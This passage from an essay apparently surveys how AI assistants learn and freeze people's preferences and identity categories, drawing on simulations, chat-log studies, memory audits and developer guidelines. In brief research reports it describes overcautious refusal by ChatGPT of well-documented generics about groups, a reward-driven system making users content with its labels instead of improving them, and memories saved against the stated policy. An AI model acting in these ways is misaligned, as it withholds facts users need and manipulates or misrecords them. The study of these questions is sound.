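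#### Telling change from noise

All of these rules also require a system to recognise when a change has happened. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, six of which were repeated in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, all within about two weeks, answers to the same pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

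Few of these people can have acquired new moral values in two weeks. But some did seem to change how they decided, for example by coming to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others just gave varying answers. A system that always followed the latest answer would treat that variation as a real change. This is a good reason to use some prior, even a weak one. In the Beta example, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a member who picks A 70% of the time would pick it 8 times or fewer in only about 1 of every 200 sets of 20 choices. With only two or three choices, the system could not tell luck from a real change.

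Over longer periods, life events give better clues. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once before it and again about two weeks later. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement will also be noise, but it suggests that most events leave people's preferences roughly unchanged and a minority shift several at once.

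Li and colleagues then built six-month chat histories for invented users. In one, a woman who likes philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice, though she never says so when she mentions the job. They tested 25 models on which of five replies the user would now prefer, and the most accurate was right 52.8% of the time. When they were wrong, all 25 chose the reply that fit the old preference more often than an even spread of mistakes would produce. The bias was modest, at 29% of wrong answers instead of 25%. Models also did badly on preferences that had never changed, so much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant facts.

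The most useful result for designers came from testing two newer models on 200 of the questions. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't help. If Rafael mentioned his divorce and his new boyfriend, an assistant would do better to ask whether he still wanted the filter than to search its records again.

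### When the categories change

In all these models, the list of things a person can want stays fixed. A DR-MDP allows someone to move between cognitive states, but the designer must specify the states of the world and the possible reward functions at the start. A change of category alters the terms in which people state their preferences, and it can happen without any change in those preferences.

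Suppose a dating app in 2005 offers two boxes, "man" and "woman", and a user asks to see only women. Ten years later, the app adds "non-binary", and some people who had ticked "woman" switch to the new box. The user hasn't changed her mind, but her original request doesn't settle whether the app should still show her these people. Because she had only two options, she may have meant "anyone but men" or women in particular.

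Group averages have the same problem. If a group that picks A 70% of the time splits in half, each half might pick A 70% of the time, or one might pick it 95% of the time and the other 45%. Both cases fit the old average, so a system that stored only Beta(70, 30) could not tell which was true, while one that stored each member's choices could regroup them under the new labels.

#### De Blanc's corridor

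*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general form of this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, a goal stated in the old terms may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. Soares's diamond-valuing system faces one when it learns new physics.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. The agent works out, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. It then values the new state accordingly:

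new value of a state = sum over old states of (probability of correspondence × old value)

The agent finds these probabilities by looking for the translation that best lets each model stand in for the other. Suppose it translates its position into the old model, predicts there what a step to the right will do, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the agent expects to see.

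De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to be in the one at the right-hand end. It can detect when it is at either end but can't tell the inner cells apart. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program matched the old ends to the new ends with near certainty, and matched the new middle cell about equally to the two old inner cells. The agent's goal is therefore still to be at the right-hand end, which is surely what its designer would have wanted.

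The same translation would have preserved a different goal less precisely. If the agent had wanted the second cell from the left, the new second cell would have a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, so a goal that had applied to only one cell would now partly apply to another. The dating app's user is in a similar position, except that she can answer a question about it.

The corridor is also an easy case because both models describe the same building, which doesn't change when the agent's model does. Someone translating between *parda* and the boxes on a form in Boston could predict a woman's answer by estimating how often women who call themselves *parda* tick each American box. But that estimate would not show whether her wish to meet other *parda* women should become a wish to meet Hispanic women, since the two groups share few of the things that made the first one matter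 to her. As Hacking argued, people also respond to new categories, so unlike the building, they may change when the categories do.

De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would take too much computation. De Blanc ends by suggesting that researchers study how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Historians of sexuality have been arguing over many such cases.

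### Can a system learn categories that move?

De Blanc's agent can detect that it has a new model, but Lu and colleagues examine systems that never get one because their designers fixed the categories in the data before training began. Lu and colleagues use three contrasts to describe what such systems get wrong.

The first choice is between discrete categories and a continuous scale. A form that offers only "heterosexual" and "homosexual" has no accurate option for Alice, a hypothetical woman who considers herself mostly straight. A scale would help her, but Lu and colleagues doubt that scales would help in general. A number for skin tone does not measure how strongly someone identifies as Black, which also depends on upbringing and on who else is present.

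Their second contrast, static versus contextual, concerns people like Bob, who answers differently at work and on a dating app. A system that stores a label for each setting still assumes that Bob has one correct label in each and that its list of labels is right. The third contrast, essential versus co-constructed, concerns this assumption. Lu and colleagues hold that an identity arises between people, as they describe themselves and respond to how others describe them, so the data contain no true label for a system to discover.

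They therefore criticise systems that infer a person's "type". In one project they discuss, a game-playing agent tries to infer the "true type" of its partner. In another, a robot sorts the ways people do a task into a few typical strategies and infers which one its human partner is following. Lu and colleagues argue that true types make sense for artificial agents, because somebody programmed them in, but that a person has no true type and gets no say in which types the machine uses.

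The objection has more force against some systems than others. A robot that sorts people by how they carry a table only needs to predict the next few seconds, and it can drop the type if the prediction fails. The quiz app's groups are also types in this sense, and the app revises each student's membership as answers come in. The danger grows when a type outlasts the task that produced it, or when a developer names it after a social group, for example by labeling a fairly harmless cluster of users who like the same films "gay men".

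#### Two sketches

Lu and colleagues also outline two ways a system might learn identity differently. One uses multilevel optimisation, in which two parts of a system learn together and each depends on the other's result. They first consider a pair of networks in which one sorts people into identity categories and the other generates examples that are hard to sort, but they find this inadequate because it needs labelled people to begin with. They prefer an actor–critic design, a standard arrangement in which one part acts and the other estimates how well the actions will turn out. Here the action is the identity label a person uses in a given situation, and the critic estimates how useful that label is there. Neither part needs a permanent label, so the person's label can change from office to home and from one year to the next.

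Choosing the reward is the hard part. One option they suggest is the person's satisfaction with the label, and they ask whether a system should measure or estimate it. The DR-MDP results point to a further problem. A system rewarded whenever people are content with their labels can find better labels, or it can make people more content with the ones it has. This is the same problem that real-time reward has, applied here to a system that can influence people's identities.

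The other sketch is relational. Researchers would ask members of a community to describe their own identities in free text, and then to describe one another's. A model trained on the answers would predict how a particular observer sees a particular person, instead of assigning each person a single label. It might predict that the woman from Recife is *parda* to her sister and "Hispanic" to the clerk. Such predictions would help with her question about landlords, but would be much less useful for choosing her a film.

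Such a model would reflect only the views of the people who took part, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and it would fit badly wherever those people differed from the people it served. It would also need a record of what neighbours and colleagues think each person is. Lu and colleagues mention privacy as a consideration, but it could rule the method out for a man like Bob, who does not want his colleagues' guesses about him recorded.

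Lu and colleagues built neither system and report no tests. The relational system would be easier to test, because a few dozen volunteers who know one another could supply the descriptions. Researchers could then check whether including the observer's identity improves the model's predictions of how that observer describes someone, and whether the descriptions or the observer's identity help predict what the person described wants.

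## Whether widespread AI use could freeze categories: simulations, usage data and experiments

A value-learning system that holds one person to old preferences leaves everyone else free to change. If nearly everyone relied on such systems, a whole society might change more slowly, and its identity categories might last longer than they otherwise would. For that to happen, five things would have to be true, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others:

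1. Assistants describe people in broad generalisations about familiar groups. Several studies measure how often language models generalise, but few look at what they write about social groups.
2. People pick up wording and opinions from assistants. Experiments show that they do, mostly over short periods.
3. Whole populations become more alike as a result. The evidence is better for writing than for beliefs.
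4. New models learn from people whom older models influenced, which strengthens the effect. Theory and simulations support this, and a study of real conversations found mixed results.
5. People then change category less often, or new categories catch on more slowly. None of the studies below measured either.

### A simulated society in which everyone has an assistant

At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. Values are positions in a space of 60 dimensions, and the simulation tracks three positions for each person:

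- V, the values the person holds now
- M, the assistant's estimate of those values, which is a running average of what it has observed
- E, the "environment", meaning the values that would serve the person best under present conditions

E drifts slowly and sometimes jumps. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the person's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

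With λ = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way. The person's values change too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + w_learn (E − V) + α (M − V) + influence of friends + random exploration

Here w_learn is how fast people learn from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its estimate. The estimate is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls people towards their own past.

If E drifts steadily in one direction, the person ends up trailing it by a constant distance:

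lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) × drift per step

The default settings are λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05. When the assistant has no pull (α = 0), the lag is 20 steps' worth of drift. The person closes 5% of the gap at each step, and 5% of 20 is one step's drift, so the person keeps pace.

With α = 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. The assistant's estimate trails the person by ten steps' drift, and the assistant pulls the person back by a tenth of that distance, or one step's drift. To keep pace, the person must therefore learn two steps' worth from experience at each step, which requires a gap of 40 steps. A step has no fixed length, so these figures cannot be converted into years.

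The formula also shows how much faster updating helps. The table gives the lag, in steps' drift, for different values of λ and α.

| How fast the assistant updates (λ) | No pull (α = 0) | Moderate pull (α = 0.1) | Strong pull (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 120 | 520 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 24 | 40 |

An assistant that updates quickly removes most of the extra lag, though never all of it. Fast updating also makes the estimate noisier, because people's answers vary even when their values don't, as Keswani and colleagues found with choices about kidney patients. At λ = 0.5, the latest observation makes up half of the estimate.

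#### Sudden changes

Tomašev and colleagues also made E jump and counted the steps until people's average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility in the model measures how well people's values suit their conditions. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, and much longer when a strong pull (α above 0.25) was combined with slow updating (λ below 0.1).

In a run with an especially large jump, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong one (α = 0.5) were still far from E when the run ended 120 steps later. They kept using their assistants throughout, because people in the model stop only when an assistant's estimate differs from their own values, and here both were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

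They describe the second population as trapped, but they also prove that in the basic model the effect of any jump eventually fades. At the default settings, their equations imply that a person closes half the gap in about 14 steps with no pull, 25 steps with α = 0.1 and 80 steps with α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, more than a third of the gap would remain after 120 steps, so a long delay would look permanent in a run that stops there. The assistant in this model only lags behind the person. Unlike the systems in Carroll and colleagues' examples of reward lock-in, it has no goal of keeping anyone the same.

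One proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever someone falls behind E. This worked only when the assistant also updated faster. Otherwise its old estimate dragged the person back once the pull returned. A real assistant cannot observe E, so it would need some other sign that its user was falling behind. The remedy also assumes that E is changing for the better. If a society were turning against a minority, an assistant that slowed its user's adjustment might do some good, and the researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish such cases.

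#### Effects that last

Two extensions of the model produce something closer to freezing. In one, the assistant's estimate also moves towards fixed values chosen by its developer. Suppose conditions favour +1 for one group and −1 for another, the developer's values are at 0, and the estimate moves towards the user's values and the developer's at the same rate. With the default settings and no influence from friends, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 and stay there as long as the developer's values don't change.

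In the other extension, institutions partly follow what people think, so E slows down when people lag. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, E moves at half its original speed when assistants have no pull, and at a third of it when α = 0.1. A plausible example is a census office that adds a category only after many people ask for it. If assistants delayed those requests, the census form would change later, and people would have less reason to think of themselves in the new way.

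### What the simulation holds fixed

Each simulated person belongs to a group, which determines part of their E. People cannot leave their group, and groups never split, merge or appear. The model can represent a change in what members of a category want, as happened with the jobs that women in Lúcia's neighbourhood wanted. But it cannot show whether assistants make people less likely to change category or new categories less likely to emerge, because neither can happen in the model.

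Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each person degrees of membership in several groups, but they did not simulate this. The list of groups would also still be fixed. A more direct test would let people switch groups when their values moved closer to another group's, while their assistants kept using the old label for a while. Researchers could compare the number of switches with and without assistants.

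The people in the simulation also don't age or die, and no young people join them. In the Stockholm surveys, much of the growth in bisexual identification seems to have come from younger people entering the population, so the simulation may leave out one of the main ways categories change. Assistants could slow change among adults but still have little effect on a generation that grows up with different words, unless those young people also learn their words from assistants.

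### When a model learns from the people it advises

The simulated assistants mostly learn from one person each. But companies usually train a chat model on data from many people and then give it to all of them, so one person's opinion can reach everyone else through the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief.

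Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People then treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The system learns from their new, more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

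The outcome depends on how much the system trusts each person, λ₁, and how much each person trusts the system, λ₂. (Neither is related to the λ in the previous model.) A trust of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. The threshold is

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, repeated opinions fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it, repeated opinions grow with every cycle until they outweigh the measurements, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 ended on a false value.

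With a million people, a trust of 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If a system averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1 for a group of any size. The population then locks in only if people trust the system more than they trust themselves. Whether real systems are above the threshold therefore depends on how training weighs each user, not only on the number of users.

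The model also assumes that there is a true answer. This is reasonable for a question such as what share of women want to work near home, since a population could become confidently wrong about it. The assumption fits much less well when the question is which genders exist, because the answer depends partly on what people believe.

#### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, play 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Another copy of the model played an expert authority that read all 100 opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people revised their opinions according to how much trust the researchers had told them to have.

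On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range. Opinions on Ginsburg started in two clusters, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9. But the simulated people were copies of one model and received no new evidence between rounds. Real users argue with their families and read the news, and some distrust chatbots. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement when such influences are absent.

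#### A year of real conversations

The same researchers looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and scored how far apart two randomly chosen ideas were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Their main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion.

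On these subjects, diversity fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, diversity fell for both models. The researchers suggest that it sometimes rose because people were learning to use the models for more things.

A second test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If newer versions had learned from users and were narrowing what people talked about, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at those dates, while most other influences would change gradually. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. At one switch, other measures gave no clear result, and one leaned towards more diversity. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

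Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why diversity dropped. A narrower range of subjects also need not mean a narrower range of beliefs. For example, someone who finds that a new version writes good sermons may ask it for more without changing their religion. The data can't show whether anyone came to describe themselves differently.

### Evidence that AI makes people more alike

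Evidence that AI changes how people write is stronger. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and had helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. People also seem to pick up the models' vocabulary in speech. One study it cites found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted talk since ChatGPT's release, and that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them.

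AI assistance can also improve each person's work while making a group's work more similar. In another experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos describe, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cite research that found less variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. They attribute this partly to training, which biases models towards likely text, and say this bias also flattens how models portray groups. Some of the stylistic differences that disappear had given clues to a writer's age, gender or personality.

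AI can also change people's opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another study they cite, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result is the opposite of freezing, because the AI weakened beliefs that people already held.

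Most experiments cover a single session or a small group. As Liapis and Panagopoulos note, they do not show when many small effects add up to a change in what a community's words mean. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that no one has studied the full loop, in which AI makes people more alike and those people then supply the training data for the next models. Developers who filter AI-written text out of their training data still cannot remove AI's earlier influence on the people who wrote the rest.

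Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think that whether AI makes people more alike depends on how many companies supply the models, how much the models differ, and whether people follow their advice. Personalised assistants might preserve differences between people, but in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues they also kept each person closer to their own past.

### What one sentence about a group can do

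An assistant can affect how people think about a category without expressing an opinion on it. Linguists call a sentence like "Girls like pink" a generic, meaning that it describes a category without specifying how many of its members it covers. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews experiments on what people conclude from such sentences.

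In a typical study, children looked through a 16-page picture book about an invented group, the Zarpies. Each page showed one Zarpie with a new trait. Some children heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who heard the generic version were more likely to conclude that Zarpies are born with their traits, keep them wherever they grow up, and can't be any other way. Across such studies, the effect appeared in adults as well as in children aged four to nine and lasted at least several days.

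Whether a sentence describes a group or an individual can matter more to children than what it says. Some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it, which should make the trait seem learned. They still saw the group as more natural and fixed than did children who heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. Adults were more sensitive to content. They came to see traits as inborn after hearing generic statements about biology, but not about social habits.

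Ordinary conversation shows a similar pattern. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* recorded 192 parents talking about gender with children aged three to five. Children whose parents used more generics held more essentialist beliefs, even when the generics were neutral or went against stereotypes, such as "Girls play football". This correlation may arise because parents who already think of gender as natural use more generics and also pass on the belief in other ways.

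In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) dispute that hearing generics leads children to believe in essences. They told 240 children about the "Vawnsies", using generics about either bodies ("Vawnsies have freckles on their feet") or customs ("Vawnsies spin in circles when the sun goes down"). They then asked whether a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman would grow up to have these traits. Children said yes 65% of the time for bodily traits and 27% for customs. The youngest, aged four and five, did not distinguish between the two and tended to think upbringing explained both. Rhodes and colleagues caution that essentialism has several parts, so a test of one part cannot rule out an effect on the others.

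Even so, children in Noyes and Keil's study accepted 87% of the time that a particular Vawnsie had a trait "because" he or she was a Vawnsie. A child can believe that upbringing makes Vawnsies spin at sunset and still expect the next Vawnsie to spin. Generics might therefore lead people to explain members' traits by their category, even when they know that society created the category. When someone is deciding whether a label still fits, expecting members to share a trait could matter as much as believing in essences.

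### How often language models generalise about groups

Language models use more generics than people do in at least some kinds of writing. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) scored argumentative essays clause by clause and found that language models' essays were more generic than people's. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for human writers. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Different audiences can also interpret the same generic differently, which may add to the problem (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, *Generics in science communication*, 2026).

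These studies cover generics of all kinds, including sentences about drugs, and models may be more careful when they write about people. Zhu (2026), in *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, found that ChatGPT-3.5 often, though inconsistently, hedged or refused generics about social groups, even when they described well-documented patterns such as women's risk of attack when walking alone at night. Zhu regards this as a fault because it hides facts that people need, and recommends allowing such statements when the model also explains how far they apply. Newer models may behave differently.

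Other studies have measured related patterns in how models describe social groups. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, found that models described members of lower-status groups as more alike, a bias people also have. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, measured how abstractly six open models wrote about social groups. Asking a model to write as a member of a particular group did little to change this, so personas are unlikely to reliably produce more concrete descriptions.

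A direct answer would require counting generics about social groups in everyday chatbot replies and comparing them with what people write. Tools for doing this exist. *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?* (2024) used a classifier to find generics about political, gender and ethnic groups in more than a million tweets. One complication the paper cites is that people often misremember statements with a quantity in them as generics. An assistant could write that 60% of the women in a survey preferred something, and its reader might remember only that women prefer it.

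### Faster change, or one country's categories everywhere

Assistants could also speed up changes in how people see themselves. Someone in a town where nobody talks about being gay can privately ask a chatbot about a feeling they have had for years, and may learn a word for it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI may give marginalised people access to information and alternatives they would otherwise lack. Hacking's account of multiple personality shows how quickly a new way to be a person can spread once talk shows and therapists promote it. A chatbot reaches more people than a talk show and can apply the idea to each user's own life.

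The new categories may come mostly from a few places. Sourati and colleagues argue that models draw people towards the norms of richer, English-speaking populations, because more of the training text comes from those populations. In an experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. That result concerns style, but categories have also spread through language before. Arabic speakers, for example, adopted a term that translated a European concept of sexual deviance. An assistant that explains hijra as a kind of nonbinary person might likewise change how some young people in Dhaka understand the word.

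This could look like rapid change in Dhaka and no change in California. Over time, the two places would share more categories, and those categories would be harder to replace because no community nearby would be using different ones. On this view, the spread of one country's categories could be an early stage of lock-in. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, fixed developer values similarly moved both groups a long way and then held them there.

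Surveys could help show which of these things is happening. Researchers could add a question about AI use to a panel such as Understanding Society, then compare how often heavy and light users change their labels. Age would complicate the comparison, because younger people seem more willing to seek guidance from AI and also change labels more often. An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers in Recife an assistant that uses either Brazilian or American terms for race, and some months later ask them to describe themselves in their own words. If people with the American version wrote *parda* less often, that would be direct evidence that assistants can move people from one set of categories to another.

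## How deployed systems and their makers handle identity

Advertising platforms have sorted users into groups and sold access to them. Chat assistants mostly keep notes about individual users, and some of those notes mention a group. Developers have published rules for how assistants should use what they know, and European law limits what companies may infer or store. But auditors need data on race and gender to find out whether a system treats groups unequally. A developer therefore has to decide whether auditors can use a category without the category affecting the system's predictions of what each user wants.

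### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" labels

In the mid-2010s, Facebook let advertisers in the United States choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", using the labels African American, Hispanic and Asian American. It never asked users their race. Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes recount that Facebook assigned the labels based on users' activity, such as the pages they engaged with, and insisted that affinity was not the same as race. While that distinction may hold for an advertiser choosing who sees a film trailer, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that advertisers could also use the labels to exclude people from housing ads, and US law forbids racial discrimination in housing.

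Facebook restricted the labels in 2017 and dropped them in 2020. Benthall and Haynes cite research showing that advertisers could still discriminate without them. Facebook's software could also produce a skewed audience that the advertiser had not asked for. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with the same broad targeting. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, and their ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The software predicted who would respond to each ad, and its predictions differed by race.

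### What ChatGPT remembers

The best evidence on chatbot memory comes from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their records under European data-protection law and donated them to researchers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved for 65 of these users. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and found no user request to save anything in 96% of cases, though they would have missed requests worded differently.

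OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as race, religion or health, unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the memories contained data in a category that European law specially protects, and more than half of the users with memories had at least one such memory. Health appeared in 61% of the sensitive memories. The other 56 or so, fewer than 3% of all memories, contained only other kinds of sensitive data, such as religion or ethnicity. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. They also leave out gender, which is not in the protected category.

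About half of the memories ChatGPT saved about users contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a wish or preference. Dash and colleagues suggest that advertisers can work with broad audience segments, but an assistant that talks to one person for months needs to know what that person is trying to do. Memories of wishes and preferences resemble the value profiles that usually predicted ratings better than demographics did in experiments by Sorensen and colleagues.

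Notes about goals can be wrong too. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not something the user had said. Dash and colleagues had a model compare the memories with each user's full history. The model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the weakly supported or unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have access to.

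### What users can see and correct

Dash and colleagues studied the older form of memory, a list of separate entries. ChatGPT now also has a version that keeps a running summary and updates it as the user's circumstances change. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can type a correction into the summary or tell ChatGPT that something is out of date. Lúcia could change "Catholic" to "Pentecostal" in a few seconds if she knew the entry was there.

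She might not know, because the summary can leave out details that ChatGPT may still use, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. If she selected "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT would bring up her old church less often, but the original conversation would remain. Deleting that conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so she would have to delete both to remove the information.

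A guess about a user's identity is even harder to correct if ChatGPT never saves it. When chat history is on, ChatGPT may use the name on the account when it seems relevant, and earlier experiments found that a first name can shift a model's answers. If a user's name changed a recommendation, the user would find no saved entry to delete. A temporary chat with personalisation off excludes memories and custom instructions, but the user's dialect can still show in their messages.

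In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou, Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested for some of these effects by giving ChatGPT the same requests from users with different names and having another model look for harmful stereotypes. They found such stereotypes in fewer than 1% of the cases where the name changed the answer. That is reassuring about names, but OpenAI was testing its own product and has since replaced those models. Tonneau and colleagues later found that models often fail to connect a name with a race, so a low rate in a test of names is weak evidence about users who reveal their race in other ways.

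### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one addition, "consider context carefully", covers memories and earlier conversations.

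KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises OpenAI's new rules on context. A model should weigh the benefit of using information about someone against the risk that it is old, misread or wrong for the audience, and should not use it "merely because it is available". In OpenAI's example, a woman who once told ChatGPT that she was pregnant asks for a draft message to colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

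The Model Spec also limits how far a model may go in inferring a person's deeper wishes. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model may point out consequences and help a user reflect, but it must not act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it predicts. Rafael, at twenty-five, asked his assistant to filter out anything about gay life. Under this rule, the assistant could ask whether he still wanted the filter, but it could not remove it just because it expected him to come out at forty.

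Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, the current constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith give Claude fewer rules and rely more on its judgement. They say Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and should respect people's decisions about their own lives. They also count needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault. Asking Lúcia about alcohol before ordering drinks for a wedding would fit this guidance, but asking about her church before fixing a spreadsheet would not.

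The next table applies these general rules to identity. The right-hand column is an inference from the rules, not something either company has published.

| Company | Published rule | What follows for identity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A one-off request is not a lasting preference | Asking for Lent recipes does not make a user Catholic |
| OpenAI | Keep what the user said apart from what the model inferred | A record should show who supplied the label "gay" |
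| OpenAI | An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank | If a user says how to address him, a stereotype should not change it |
| OpenAI | Information that suits one setting may not suit another | What Bob says about dating stays out of his work emails |
| Anthropic | Don't assume too much about what a user "really" wants | A first name is a poor reason to change a recommendation |
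| Anthropic | Respect users' decisions about their own lives | A user can change label without giving reasons |

On disputed political topics such as abortion, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to discuss the arguments but by default keep its opinion to itself. OpenAI wrote "intellectual freedom" into an earlier Model Spec so that people could explore and debate difficult subjects. But an assistant that withholds its opinion still has to choose which words to use. If it helps someone in Dhaka design a registration form, it has to suggest a list of genders, and it takes a side if it leaves out "hijra".

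OpenAI has also added a default that its models follow relevant social norms, which could conflict with its aim of strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Suppose a Dalit groom asks for help planning a procession on horseback in a village where upper-caste neighbours object. Following the local norm would mean discouraging him. An assistant that put his choice first would warn him of the danger and help him plan. Helping him seems closer to the Model Spec as a whole, but someone still has to decide whose norms are relevant.

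Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases. The pregnancy example fits this criticism, since hardly anyone would want the draft to reveal the pregnancy. A more useful example would be a user who mentioned her religion a year ago and now asks whether to leave her husband. The memories that Dash and colleagues analysed date from before the new rules, so repeating their study would help show whether the rules have changed what ChatGPT saves.

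### Why auditors need the categories

The best reason to keep fixed categories is that some discrimination can't be detected without them. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) describe a tool that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of sickness. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less money was spent on them, and the tool rated them as healthier than they were. Only 17.7% of the patients it selected were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%.

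The patient risk-scoring tool that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 did not use race, so entering the same patient once as White and once as Black would not have exposed its bias. They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score, a comparison they could make only because the records included race. A chat assistant could fail in a similar way if it learned from how long people keep chatting. If one group had less free time, the assistant might underestimate how much help that group wanted.

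The simplest fairness measure in Carey and Wu's guide asks whether a system gives a good outcome equally often to two groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

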